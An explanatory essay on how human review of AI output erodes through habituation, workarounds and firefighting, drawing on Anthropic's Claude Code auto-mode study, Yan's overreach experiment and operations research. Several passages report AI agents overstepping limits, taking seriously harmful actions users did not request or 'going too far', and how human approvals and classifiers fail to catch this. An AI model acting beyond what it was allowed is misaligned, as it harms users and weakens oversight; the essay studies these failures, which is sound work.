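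The insurance team's procedure may require reviewers to open the patient's file before they confirm a refusal. One reviewer starts to skip the file when a draft quotes the policy clearly. Nothing bad happens, so colleagues do the same, and new reviewers learn the shorter procedure as the normal one. The habit then no longer depends on any one person's trust in the AI system, and replacing the reviewers would not remove it.

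Hearing of no mistakes is very weak evidence that the refusals were correct. If 2% of refusals are wrong and patients appeal one wrong refusal in twenty, only one refusal in a thousand leads to a justified appeal. A reviewer who confirms 100 refusals without opening any of the files has about a 90% chance of hearing of no mistakes. After 1,000 refusals, the chance is still 37%.

The shuttle engineers saw the damaged seals and argued about them, but reviewers who miss an error usually see no sign of a problem. A safety margin could therefore start to erode more easily in AI review. However, Vaughan's book is the history of one disaster, and she also describes heavy pressure to keep to the launch schedule. The book explains how a safety margin can disappear without anyone choosing to give it up, but not how often this happens.

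### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The AI company Anthropic has measured how well people catch a rare bad action by an AI agent. Its tool Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a computer, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve these actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that most individual and team plans would use "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones, replaces most of the approval requests. The announcement describes a study with 1,053 paid professional testers.

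The testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor, did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, or 5%, so they would have added very little as a second check.

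Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

This fits habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated signal that rarely matters. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The comparison is fair if the vendor placed the commands at random, but the announcement does not say that it did. People who got through more than 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in each group.

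Habituation during the session cannot be the main reason for the low detection rate, because testers who saw the command early still approved it about 83% of the time. They may have already formed the habit using similar tools, or they may never have regarded the requests as a serious check.

Anthropic published the results in an announcement promoting its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, and developers who could lose their own files might be more careful. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which would make the true rate even lower. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that these problems are unlikely to reverse it for commands of this kind, but the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work.

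Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, an approval rate has the same defect as a count of errors found. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them.

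A better clue is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them before it starts work. So they do not simply approve whatever appears on the screen. A plan comes up less often than a permission request, and it gives the user a real choice about the result. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, while a command is usually just a step towards something they have already asked for. The contrast is consistent with habituation without proving it. (Many users also change their settings so that fewer requests appear, a workaround that belongs to the next section.)

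The company also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people using it may have differed from other users in their skill or their work.

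In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. The earlier Anthropic post was more cautious about comparing the classifier with people. In that post's test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and the company said that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

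People did much better in another experiment than they did at Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Some approved each action themselves, some relied on an automated review, and others set standing rules in advance. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval by people and 14.5 points less than automated review. Approval by people therefore blocked about 5.6 points more than automated review, too small a gap to show that it was better.

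The frequency of bad actions may explain much of the difference. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, so people saw one every two or three requests. They had also judged several examples before they began. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 requests that gave them no reason to object. The studies also used different people, tasks and automated reviewers, so a proper test would vary only how often the agent misbehaves. In ordinary use, bad actions are probably much closer to one in hundreds than to seven in 18.

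## How workarounds hide a shortage of review time

Reviewers who have too much to check, or who see little point in checking, can also change the procedure so that fewer decisions reach them. They might approve a whole class of actions in advance, or sign a day's drafts together. These are workarounds, improvised ways to keep work moving without fixing what is holding it up. They help the reviewer immediately, but they also remove the delays and complaints from which a manager would have seen that the team needs more people, so the shortage can persist.

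### An engine plant short of engineers

*The Problem with Workarounds is that They Work* (Morrison, 2009) describes this process at an American manufacturer of recreational vehicles. Morrison studied one of its engine plants for 20 months from June 2000, as the plant adopted lean manufacturing, a way of cutting waste that relies heavily on ideas from production workers. The first work group to try the new methods often ran out of parts that the assembly line needed at first. After a few months, the share of its parts in sufficient stock had risen from 70% to 94%. Several months later, the group had dropped some of the new practices and its performance had declined.

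The trouble began with a shortage of support staff. Engineers and maintenance staff had to carry out most of the improvements that production workers suggested, and they couldn't keep up. One union official said it took a month to get lines painted on the floor.

The support staff improvised. Under the new methods, an engineer was supposed to plan each change with the workers it affected. But three to five operators might each want a new machine in a different place, and the discussion could take a long time. An engineer could finish sooner by deciding alone and then asking the operators to sign the plan.

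The engineers got the changes made by working alone, and emergencies became rarer. Managers saw the progress and felt less need to assign more support staff, which would have meant finding people with the right skills and taking them off other jobs. The engineers therefore remained short of time and kept working alone.

Morrison represents this as two balancing loops that close the same gap between the work people want done and the work they complete. Managers assign more people in one loop, and employees use workarounds in the other. The workarounds close the gap faster, which removes the pressure on managers to add people. A reinforcing loop then makes the shift to workarounds hard to reverse. Engineers and operators who plan together get quicker at it, and the operators learn enough about the process to suggest better ideas. When engineers work alone, the plant loses these gains, and planning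 together becomes even less attractive.

### When a shortage becomes chronic

*You Can't Get There From Here* (Morrison, 2003) simulates the same plant. The model tracks the tasks waiting for support staff, people's experience of working together, and the plant's process capability, measured in units produced per week. Capability deteriorates unless improvements renew it, and each improvement does more good if the people involved have worked together before.

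In one simulation, Morrison adds 15 new ideas in week 8 but no extra staff time. Capability then falls below its original level for a long time, because the longer backlog pushes support staff to work alone. In another simulation, 60 new ideas come with a matching amount of extra staff time, spread over ten weeks. Capability rises and then falls back, much as it did in the real plant. It keeps rising after the extra staff time ends only if there was enough of it to take the plant past a tipping point, beyond which growing experience makes each later improvement easier.

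A shortage can therefore outlast temporary help, even if the help matches the visible workload. Morrison concludes that real needs are often much greater than the people involved realise. These simulations assume that the extra hours are provided, so they do not test whether managers would provide them.

An example with invented figures shows how the managers' response can make a shortage chronic. The insurance team in the earlier example needs 360 hours a week for 15-minute checks and repairs, but has 300. Suppose each week workarounds remove 30% of the shortage the supervisor can still see, and the supervisor adds enough staff to cover 2% of it. After ten weeks, the visible shortage shrinks from 60 hours to about one. Workarounds eventually cover 56 of the 60 hours, while new staff cover fewer than four, about an eighth of one reviewer's week. Hiring then stops because nobody sees a reason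 for it.

If the supervisor also counted the hours that workarounds cover, the same cautious hiring rule would add 39 hours within a year and about 53 within two. Slow hiring would still delay the remedy, but the shortage goes unremedied because the supervisor doesn't count those hours.

### Why good staff can prolong a shortage

Morrison (2015), in a journal article also called *The problem with workarounds is that they work*, says a workaround solves a problem on the front line but also hides the weakness that caused it. Working alone solves the problem for an engineer with a long list of tasks, because the machine gets installed, but it also hides the shortage. If the engineers had been less resourceful, the assembly line would have kept stopping, and managers would have had to find out why.

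Pride in the results can hide the shortage further. Some months into the programme, seven production workers gave the plant's managers a half-hour progress report. The need for support staff took up one bullet point in 23 slides and less than two minutes of discussion. The managers were so impressed that they had the group repeat the presentation for other managers, including the senior executives of the manufacturing division. By then it had grown to 42 slides, but the one that mentioned support staff was gone, and a new one showed a congratulatory message from the group's main customer.

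Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, found similar behaviour among nurses. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they had chosen for a reputation for excellent nursing. Over 239 hours the nurses met 166 problems, such as missing supplies or information. In 93% of cases they did only as much about the problem as they needed to continue the patient's care. One nurse who had run out of clean linen took some from another unit, along with extra for her colleagues, which may have left that unit short.

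These nurses worked hard and cared about their work. Most of those observed for a full shift stayed about 45 minutes longer without pay. In interviews, seven out of nine said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle. About 70% believed their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own, and asking for help could look like incompetence. But coping took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift, which left even less time to deal with the causes.

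Silence does not fully explain the shortage at the engine plant, because managers knew about it to some extent and put up with it. Workers and union officials had often complained about the lack of support staff, and one production manager told Morrison that the plant would never have enough people to do everything everybody wanted. The good results probably made the shortage easier to tolerate, but a study of one plant cannot show how much of it was hidden and how much managers tolerated.

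### Four workarounds in AI review

Applying Morrison's account to AI review requires an inference at each step, and some of the inferences are safer than others:

- **Shortage.** A review team can plainly have too few hours for its volume, as the insurance example shows.
- **Improvisation.** Reviewers will probably look for quicker ways to work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 20.6% said they approve them by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver described reading nothing, testing whether the result worked and shipping it.
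- **Recovery of output.** This is also likely, because a workaround clears drafts faster and supervisors usually count cleared drafts.
- **Managers who see no problem.** This is a guess based on the plant. A manager who samples finished reviews might notice what had happened.
- **Persistence.** Whether the shortage lasts would depend partly on how soon escaped errors came back.

People in the plant could see material lying in the wrong places. The shortage could stay hidden for longer in AI review, because an unchecked draft looks the same as a checked one.

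The table lists what four likely workarounds would hide. These entries are also inferences, and a good logging system could reveal some of the missing information.

| Workaround | What the records show | What they leave out | Who is misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket approval of a class of actions | Every action had permission | Nobody looked at the individual actions | The employer |
| Batch sign-off of many drafts | A reviewer approved each draft | Each draft got only a few seconds | Supervisors, auditors and patients |
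| Review of one's own delegated work | A named person approved the result | No second person was available | Customers and auditors who expect an independent check |
| Undisclosed checking by another AI | A person approved the draft | The person had no time to check it | Supervisors, and anyone relying on human judgement |

Blanket approval also hides the AI system's requests from the reviewer, who then cannot notice when the system starts doing something new.

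Batch sign-off has a close parallel in nursing. AJN Off the Charts' *Workarounds may work but they perpetuate dysfunction* discusses nurses who scan the bar codes on medicines all at once instead of at each patient's bedside. Scanning this way may mean that the ward needs more portable computers, or more staff at busy times. Cigna's batch refusals were not a workaround, because the company designed them.

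A person who reviews work they delegated to an AI system has the advantage of knowing the task well. But if they misunderstood the task when they wrote the instructions, they will probably accept a result with the same misunderstanding.

Using a second AI system to review work can be a good idea. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of practitioners used another tool or agent to review an agent's work, and in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Hiding its use causes harm, because a supervisor who believes a person spends 15 minutes on each draft will plan next year's staffing on that basis, and nobody will examine whether the second system makes the same mistakes as the first.

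### Standing permissions in Claude Code

According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users who run Claude Code from a text terminal had written a standing rule to avoid permission requests for certain commands. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off.

This fits Morrison's account well. Approval requests slow the work, so users change their settings to speed it up again. Their employers see more finished software and may never learn that approving each action carefully would take more time than their developers have. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses reports from AI agent users, also describes people who accept the risk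 of automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session.

But the figures also fit the simpler explanation that most of the requests were not worth answering. Anthropic thinks most of them concern safe, routine commands. Many developers also run agents in an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage, and 82.2% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permission in such a setting. A developer who stops answering pointless requests is not hiding a shortage of review time, because those requests did not need review.

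The growth in standing rules is weak evidence of growing pressure. A rule normally stays in place until someone removes it, so the share of users who have one can keep rising even if nobody gets busier.

The breadth of the rules suggests that many users gave up useful requests along with pointless ones. Users who wanted to avoid only the pointless requests could have allowed just a few harmless commands, but 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. A broad rule may still be reasonable in an isolated environment.

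Salerno and colleagues note that in Yan's experiment, participants who could set standing rules for an agent mostly chose to have it ask them each time. However, they faced few requests and had no deadline of their own, and people may place less value on being asked when they are busy.

Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether people with broad rules face more requests than others, whether they work in isolated environments and whether their employers know about the rules. Anthropic's announcement reports none of this.

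### When a workaround is a sensible adaptation

Departing from a procedure is often the right thing to do. In *When do Workarounds Help or Hurt Patient Outcomes?*, a study based on a survey of more than 4,000 nurses at 63 American hospitals, Tucker, Zheng and Gardner (2020) distinguish workarounds that respond to a failure in the hospital's operations from those that don't. The first kind keeps care going and may show commitment, while the second may be a sign of poor practice.

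A workaround with a good reason can still hide a shortage if nobody able to add capacity learns about it. Suppose the insurance reviewers start signing low-risk drafts in batches. This is a sensible adaptation if they record which drafts they handled this way and tell the manager who sets the budget that full checks would have taken 60 more hours that week. The same practice is a harmful workaround if they tell no one, even if no patient has suffered yet.

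Telling a colleague about a problem is not enough if that colleague is poorly placed to correct it. Nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study often sought help from people they were close to rather than from those best placed to correct the problem. Only 7% of their responses drew attention to a problem in a way that could have led someone to look into its cause. Other staff also cannot adopt a better method if they never hear about it, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory.

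The software company Gusto appears to pass the test. According to Anthropic, permission requests were tiring Gusto's engineers and pushing them towards bypassing the checks entirely. Gusto responded by adopting Anthropic's automated classifier, which added checking capacity without adding people. Because the problem had come to light, Gusto could at least consider whether the classifier checks well enough.

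Managers who hear about a shortage may still decide not to fix it, as managers at the engine plant largely did. But they then know the organisation is checking less than its procedure requires, and they can change the procedure, reduce the volume or explain why they accept the risk.

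## How repairing missed errors crowds out preventing them

A team that is short of time can also postpone work that nobody is waiting for. The insurance reviewers could find out why the AI system keeps misreading a certain clause, improve its instructions and teach new colleagues to spot the mistake. Putting this off for a week doesn't delay any claims. But a patient whose claim they wrongly refused wants an answer now, so they correct that decision first and leave the cause of the error in place.

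Firefighting is the unplanned use of staff to fix problems discovered late, at the expense of preventing new ones. System dynamics researchers studied it in companies that design products, where engineers often spend hours meant for next year's product repairing this year's. One engineer said of the company's official way of working, "Some day I'd like to work on a project that actually uses it."

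### Two products and one team of engineers

*Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) simulates a company that launches one product a year and takes two years to develop each, so its engineers are always working on two products. They do preventive work, such as documenting what customers want, in a product's first year, and design, test and correct the product in its second.

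Preventive work adds nothing to the product itself, but it makes later design errors less likely:

P_D(s) = P_a + P_b(1 − f(s−1))

P_D(s) is the chance that engineers get a design task wrong in year s, and f(s−1) is the share of the planned preventive work they did the year before. P_a is the part of that chance that remains even if they do all the preventive work, and P_b is the part that the work can remove.

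In Repenning's example, P_a is 18.75% and P_b is 56.25%. Engineers who did all the preventive work get about 19% of design tasks wrong. Those who did half get 47% wrong, and those who did none get 75%. They redo each failed task and may fail again, so a task takes 1/(1 − P_D) attempts on average. That is 1.2 attempts after full preventive work and four after none.

The product nearest launch has priority. Engineers first do its new design tasks, then redo the ones that failed, and use any remaining hours for preventive work on the other product. Repenning says companies do this partly because a defective product can injure people and damage the company's reputation, and because a product close to launch will earn money sooner. One project manager said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

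These priorities create two balancing loops, one for new design tasks and one for failed tasks. In each, when the backlog grows, engineers spend more hours on it, and it shrinks.

Both loops can take hours away from preventive work, which starts a reinforcing loop. If engineers do less preventive work this year, they make more design errors next year, and correcting those errors leaves even fewer hours to prepare the following product. The loop can also improve matters, since engineers with fewer errors to correct have more time for prevention.

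### A temporary overload with permanent effects

In the base case, the simulated company copes well. Engineers start each year on design, move to corrections as tests reveal errors, and turn to preventive work in about the last three months. They complete the vast majority of the preventive work and do only a little firefighting just before launch.

Repenning then makes projects 20% larger for one year. The engineers do less preventive work and the next products have more defects, but the company returns to its old performance within a few years. When projects are 25% larger for one year, the company never recovers. Even after the workload returns to normal, the engineers do less preventive work each year until they do very little, and the products stay much worse.

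The overload has lasting effects because f carries over from one year to the next. During the busy year, engineers neglect the product still in its early phase. When that product reaches its final year, they get more of its design tasks wrong. Correcting these errors takes up the hours that should have become free when the overload ended.

In Repenning's illustration, which uses a simplified version of the model, engineers who do 60% of the preventive work one year do about 70% the next year and almost 95% the year after. Engineers who do only 40% do about 25% the next year, and then less. The company therefore has two stable states, in which engineers do either all the preventive work or none of it, with a tipping point in between. The company was still above the tipping point after the 20% overload, but the 25% overload pushed it below.

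Two stable states exist only if the engineers have enough time for everything when they do the preventive work, but not when they skip it. Repenning's engineers can complete 3,600 tasks a year. With full preventive work, they need about 2,030: 180 preventive tasks and about 1,850 attempts at 1,500 design tasks. Without it, they need 6,000 attempts. (By these totals, a project 25% larger would still fit into a year. The totals leave out delays such as the time testing takes, so they explain why the company can get stuck but not how large an overload it can absorb.)

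The less spare time a company has, the smaller the overload needed to push it into firefighting. With capacity for fewer than 2,030 tasks, it would slide into firefighting without any overload. With capacity for more than 6,000, it would always recover, but it would employ about three times as many engineers as it needs when things go well. Repenning points out that employing the extra engineers cancels the savings from preventive work. Firefighting also does not spread if preventive work takes more hours than it saves.

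The evidence that real companies behave this way comes mostly from interviews and observation. Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001), in *Past the Tipping Point*, draw on more than five years of research at American manufacturers in four industries. They describe a "Project X" that started late and rushed through its early work. Prototypes revealed serious flaws a few months before launch, and developers worked almost without a break to fix them. The product came out on time, and the company was pleased. But the developers had come from other projects, which kept their original schedules and then entered the design phase poorly prepared.

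This is good evidence that firefighting can spread from one project to another. It does not show where a real company's tipping point lies, which Repenning and colleagues say is hard to determine.

### Why more late testing does not help

*Why Firefighting Is Never Enough* (Black and Repenning, 2001) tests remedies using a more detailed version of the model, based on a midsize manufacturer in the American Midwest where Black spent three months in 1998. The simulated engineers design 750 parts a year, and a part they design in the early year is a third as likely to contain an error as one they design in the final year. The simulated company can absorb a one-year overload of up to about 40%, but a larger one permanently leaves quality about 15% lower.

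| Remedy | What happens after a large temporary overload |
|---|---|
| Move the date of the prototype build, which tests every part designed so far | The decline slows at best |
| Correct only the most important 20% of errors found in the final year | Quality settles slightly higher but does not recover |
| Postpone undesigned parts six months before launch | The launched parts are good, but postponed parts pile up and the company launches less and less of its plan |
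| Cancel undesigned parts six months before launch | Performance recovers, though only to about 96% after the largest overloads |
| Cancel undesigned parts twelve months before launch | The company launches much less for a year, then recovers fully |

In the model, the prototype build tests the product without taking any engineering hours. But at a company short of engineers, fixing the errors it reveals late in the final year draws engineers away from the next product, where their work would have prevented more errors.

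In another experiment, Black and Repenning removed the prototype builds and had engineers test parts only when they had nothing else to do. Quality fell much further at first, but the company recovered from every overload. Engineers could not correct errors they did not know about, so they moved on to the next product and designed it earlier. Black and Repenning do not recommend this, because customers might leave long before quality recovered. They conclude that more testing in the early year helps if engineers have finished enough of the design to test, but that more testing in the final year can make matters worse.

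Cancelling parts early works because it removes them before they take hours from the next product. Black and Repenning propose a fixed limit on how many projects enter detailed design, because managers who could make exceptions would probably make too many.

An insurer can't give its reviewers more time by cancelling patients' claims or leaving wrong refusals uncorrected, but it can wait before extending its AI system to another type of claim. An audit of finished decisions will add to the repair work, so the organisation needs to provide hours for those repairs as well as for the audit.

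### When each repair creates more work

Taylor and Ford (2006) used another simulation, in *Tipping point failure and robustness in single development projects*, to show that a single project can also tip. In their model, correcting one piece of work can create new tasks. For example, builders replacing a concrete column first have to put up temporary supports for the beams above it.

Ford and Taylor (2006), in *Managing Tipping Point Dynamics in Single Development Projects*, derive the point at which this gets out of hand. Suppose a share F of the tasks that people check needs redoing, and each of these creates n new tasks. For every 100 tasks checked, people finish 100(1 − F) and add 100Fn. The backlog shrinks only if they finish more than they add, so the tipping point is

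F(n + 1) = 1

In one simulation, 20% of tasks need redoing and each of these also creates one new task, so each completed task adds an average of 0.4 tasks to the backlog. In week 10, a temporary problem raises the share to 60%. Each completed task then adds an average of 1.2 tasks, and the backlog grows. Once the share falls back to 20%, the backlog shrinks again and the project finishes late. Unlike the company in Repenning's model, this project recovers when the problem ends.

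A project may not recover if people are also working to a tight deadline. When the backlog grows, they hurry and make more mistakes, which adds to the backlog. Ford and Taylor simulated a project that would normally last 25 weeks. It still finished when the deadline was 20 weeks, but when the deadline was 18 weeks, the backlog grew without end. A temporary problem and moderate deadline pressure could also make a project fail together, even though neither would alone. In that simulation, the problem was over by week 15, but the project passed its tipping point for good in week 27.

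Ford and Taylor compare this with American nuclear power plants. Unit 2 of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was due to be finished by mid-1977 but was only 49% complete by then. The owner cancelled the unit in 1995, when it was 61% complete, and revived it years later. Of 1,370 progress reports on 52 plants between 1977 and 1982, 37% showed no net progress and 5% showed a project moving backwards.

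Many of these delays happened because the government kept changing its safety rules during construction. Ford and Taylor also lacked the data to fit their model to a particular project that had tipped. The resemblance shows that the loop could produce such a record, but the changing rules might have produced it on their own.

Unit 2 of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania suggests that a project can recover. Rising costs had stopped work in 1982. When it resumed in 1986, the builder used a new design that needed fewer pipe supports, and engineers reviewed complex installations in advance. The unit was complete by August 1989. *Managing tipping point dynamics in complex construction projects* later tested the model on this project and identified three influences as potentially the strongest: the share of work that needs redoing, how closely the project's parts depend on one another, and how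 strongly the project responds to deadline pressure.

The backlog is unlikely to start growing by itself in insurance claims, because only 5% of the drafts in the earlier example contain an error, and each error would have to create 19 further tasks. In software, a correction to one part of a program can require changes in several others. If half of the changes an AI system writes need redoing, one further task for each is enough to make the backlog grow by itself.

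### Prevention and repair in AI review

Repenning's model carries over to AI review fairly easily:

| Product development | AI review |
|---|---|
| Preventive work on the next product | Writing automated tests, improving the AI system's instructions, training reviewers and analysing the causes of errors |
| Correcting the product nearest launch | Repairing escaped errors |
| Errors that preventive work cannot remove (P_a) | Errors that still escape with good instructions and well-trained reviewers |
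| The launch date | Deadlines for appeals, and customers waiting for a correction |

A review team has to fit a third task, checking, into the same hours. In the earlier example, checking and repairs already take up all the insurance team's hours, so it does no preventive work even before the volume of drafts rises. When repairs increase and checks get shorter, the next errors are therefore more likely to occur and to be missed.

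Prevention could help sooner than in product development, because a better instruction can take effect the same day, but the team may still have to wait for the benefit. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 hours improving the instructions, which prevents one escaped error a week. If each repair takes five hours and the delay is 26 weeks, as before, the team saves no repair time for half a year and does not recover the 20 hours until week 30. That gives a supervisor with a backlog today little reason to approve the work.

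Preventive work may also fail. Instructions that suit one version of an AI system may be less useful with the next, and some errors have no common cause. As in Repenning's model, skipping preventive work will not trap the team if that work would save fewer hours than it takes.

Software developers generally think it helps to do more work before code review. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. The strategies rated most helpful included having tools and the developers who wrote the code check it before it reaches a reviewer, and documenting the unwritten knowledge that AI tools lack. One developer described blocking a change and then receiving a very similar one a month later, because the AI tool did not have the context.

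In the survey, review also appeared to compete with other work for reviewers' time. Of the respondents, 28% said review affected their other duties at least half the time. Asked how this had changed since developers began writing code with AI, 32% said it happened more often and 21% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Newman and colleagues measured what developers reported, so the survey cannot show whether earlier work reduced the number of errors.

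Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily give people more time for prevention. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source software projects, whose code anyone can propose to change, after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, handled human contributions more efficiently. But submissions rose sharply at first, so maintainers had more to review. Free testing also failed to relieve the engineers in Black and Repenning's model, though there the extra work came from the errors that testing uncovered rather than from new submissions.

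### Who repairs the escaped errors

The firefighting loop runs only if the reviewing team has to repair the errors it missed. If customers or other departments deal with those errors instead, the reviewers lose no time to repairs, so worse checking does not overload them. Review can still decline through other loops, but the decline is harder to notice because the team's repair work does not increase.

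After the cut to ten-minute checks, the insurance team eventually spends 100 hours a week on repairs if all 20 missed errors come back. If patients appeal only one wrong refusal in 20, repairs take five hours. The team then appears to have 95 spare hours a week, and the insurer might decide to employ fewer reviewers, even though 19 wrong refusals a week go uncorrected.

The loop can also involve another department. If an appeals office repairs the errors that reviewers miss, it may need more staff, and the insurer may move experienced reviewers there or pay for new staff from the review budget. The review team then has fewer hours for its work, but doesn't see the errors that led to the cut.

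In open-source software, some of the additional work falls on reviewers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot became available in 2021, comparing projects in languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. Proposed changes needed 2.4% more revision after Copilot arrived. The most active contributors reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own coding activity fell by 19%.

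This shows experienced people moving from their own work to correcting other people's, as the engineers do in Repenning's model. However, the revisions happened before the projects accepted the code, so they concern errors that reviewers caught rather than ones they missed. Writing new code also differs from preventive work. The study supports the idea that the two kinds of work compete for the same hours, but it does not test the whole loop.

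*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) looks at repairs to logging, the code that records what a program does. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging written by AI agents. They mostly fixed it themselves in subsequent changes instead of asking for a correction during review. If these people are also the reviewers, the repairs take time they could have spent reviewing, and that lost time may not appear in any record of review.

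Errors that come back late are especially dangerous. Rahmandad's *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development* builds on case studies of software development at a large firm and describes an "adaptation trap". The firm adjusts its workload to what its developers seem able to handle, before it can see all the work this will create. By the time that work arrives, the firm has taken on too much and slips into firefighting.

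Telling reviewers about the errors they missed keeps their trust in the AI system realistic and lets them look for causes. But if they also have to fix those errors without extra time, they have less time to review new work and are more likely to miss further errors.

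## How managers overload reviewers by learning from short-term output

Errors discovered late can mislead managers as well as reviewers. Managers often set a team's workload by raising it a little, watching what happens, and raising it again if nothing goes wrong. This is sensible if problems show up quickly. But if output rises within days and the harm takes months to appear, even an attentive manager can overload the team.

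### More work now or better work later

A team's output depends on how long people work and on their capability, which is how much they achieve in an hour. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) use this relation to explain why most improvement programmes achieve little. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil.

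A manager whose team falls short of its target can ask people to work harder or give them time to improve how they work. Working 20% longer may add 20% to output, but only while the overtime lasts. An improvement makes every later hour more productive, but it may fail, and it takes time. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for a simple process, such as running machines in a workshop, and at several years for product development.

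People can only work so many hours, so if the pressure continues, they start to skip training, maintenance and other work that keeps their capability up. Output rises at once because they spend those hours on production, while capability declines gradually. When the decline reduces output, the manager sees a new shortfall and asks for more effort, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

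In AI review, capability includes the reviewers' skill and their knowledge of the mistakes the AI system tends to make. Suppose the ten insurance reviewers meet for an hour each week to discuss errors they missed. Cancelling the meeting frees ten hours, enough to check 40 more drafts, and nobody will notice a difference in the reviewers' knowledge by the end of that week.

### Why managers conclude that staff were slack

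Managers could escape the trap if they realised what employees had given up to produce the extra output. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers often learn the opposite. In their example, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each employee, believes that people aren't trying hard enough, and puts pressure on them. Employees find two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by cutting training and process improvement.

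The manager sees only that output has risen by six hours' worth, and takes this as proof that people had been slacking. Two of those hours did come from extra effort, so the manager is partly right but overestimates the slack by a factor of three. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. When capability declines months later, the manager is likely to think that people are slacking again.

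Employees can make the mistake worse by hiding what they skipped. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's problems would come out first. A manager who discovers this has reason to trust employees less and may monitor them more closely, which takes up more of their time.

The evidence for this error is mostly interviews. Managers at one company blamed the failure of a new development process on engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers said they had never had time to learn it. The interviews don't measure how much spare time the engineers had.

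A supervisor of AI review could make the same mistake after asking for faster checks. If reviewers clear more drafts and complaints stay level, the supervisor may conclude that the reviewers had been checking too carefully. The supervisor may also conclude that the AI system has improved, especially if they argued for buying it.

### Two software teams at one company

A manager can overload a team without thinking badly of anyone in it. *Capability erosion dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016) compares two software development organisations in one company whose capabilities diverged although they worked in similar settings. In an earlier conference paper on the study, Rahmandad calls the company Sigma and the two products Alpha and Beta. Sigma had more than 16,000 employees, and both products helped businesses manage their dealings with customers. The research included 90 interviews with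 developers, testers, sales staff, managers and others.

About 150 people worked on Alpha, whose first releases had led the market. By the time of the study, it had lost that lead because of two years of delays and poor quality, and low sales had put its future in doubt. Beta's team of more than 80, some of them at the same sites, consistently delivered good software on time.

Emergency fixes for individual customers took 30 to 50% of the Alpha team's development resources but less than 10% of the Beta team's. Alpha's developers had little time to review code or write detailed requirements. Their managers could hardly see the quality of the code while it was being written, so developers under pressure had a reason to put speed first.

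To explain how such a difference could arise, Rahmandad built a simulation in which a team's monthly output is

developers × features each writes × (1 − error rate × share of errors that testing finds)

The last factor is the share of features that pass testing. In one example, the error rate is normally 40% and testing finds 90% of the errors, so 64% of features pass. The following figures for the effects of pressure are invented. If pressure makes developers work 10% faster but raises the error rate to 44%, output increases by about 4%. If they work 25% faster but the error rate reaches 60%, output falls by about 10%, because they spend so much time redoing features. Output therefore rises with pressure up to a point and then declines.

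Errors that testing misses reach customers, and some need emergency fixes. Others stay in the code until developers correct them in a later release. One supposedly minor release of Alpha contained more than 1,000 such corrections and took as much work as a major one. Until developers correct these errors, they also make new code built on top of them more likely to fail.

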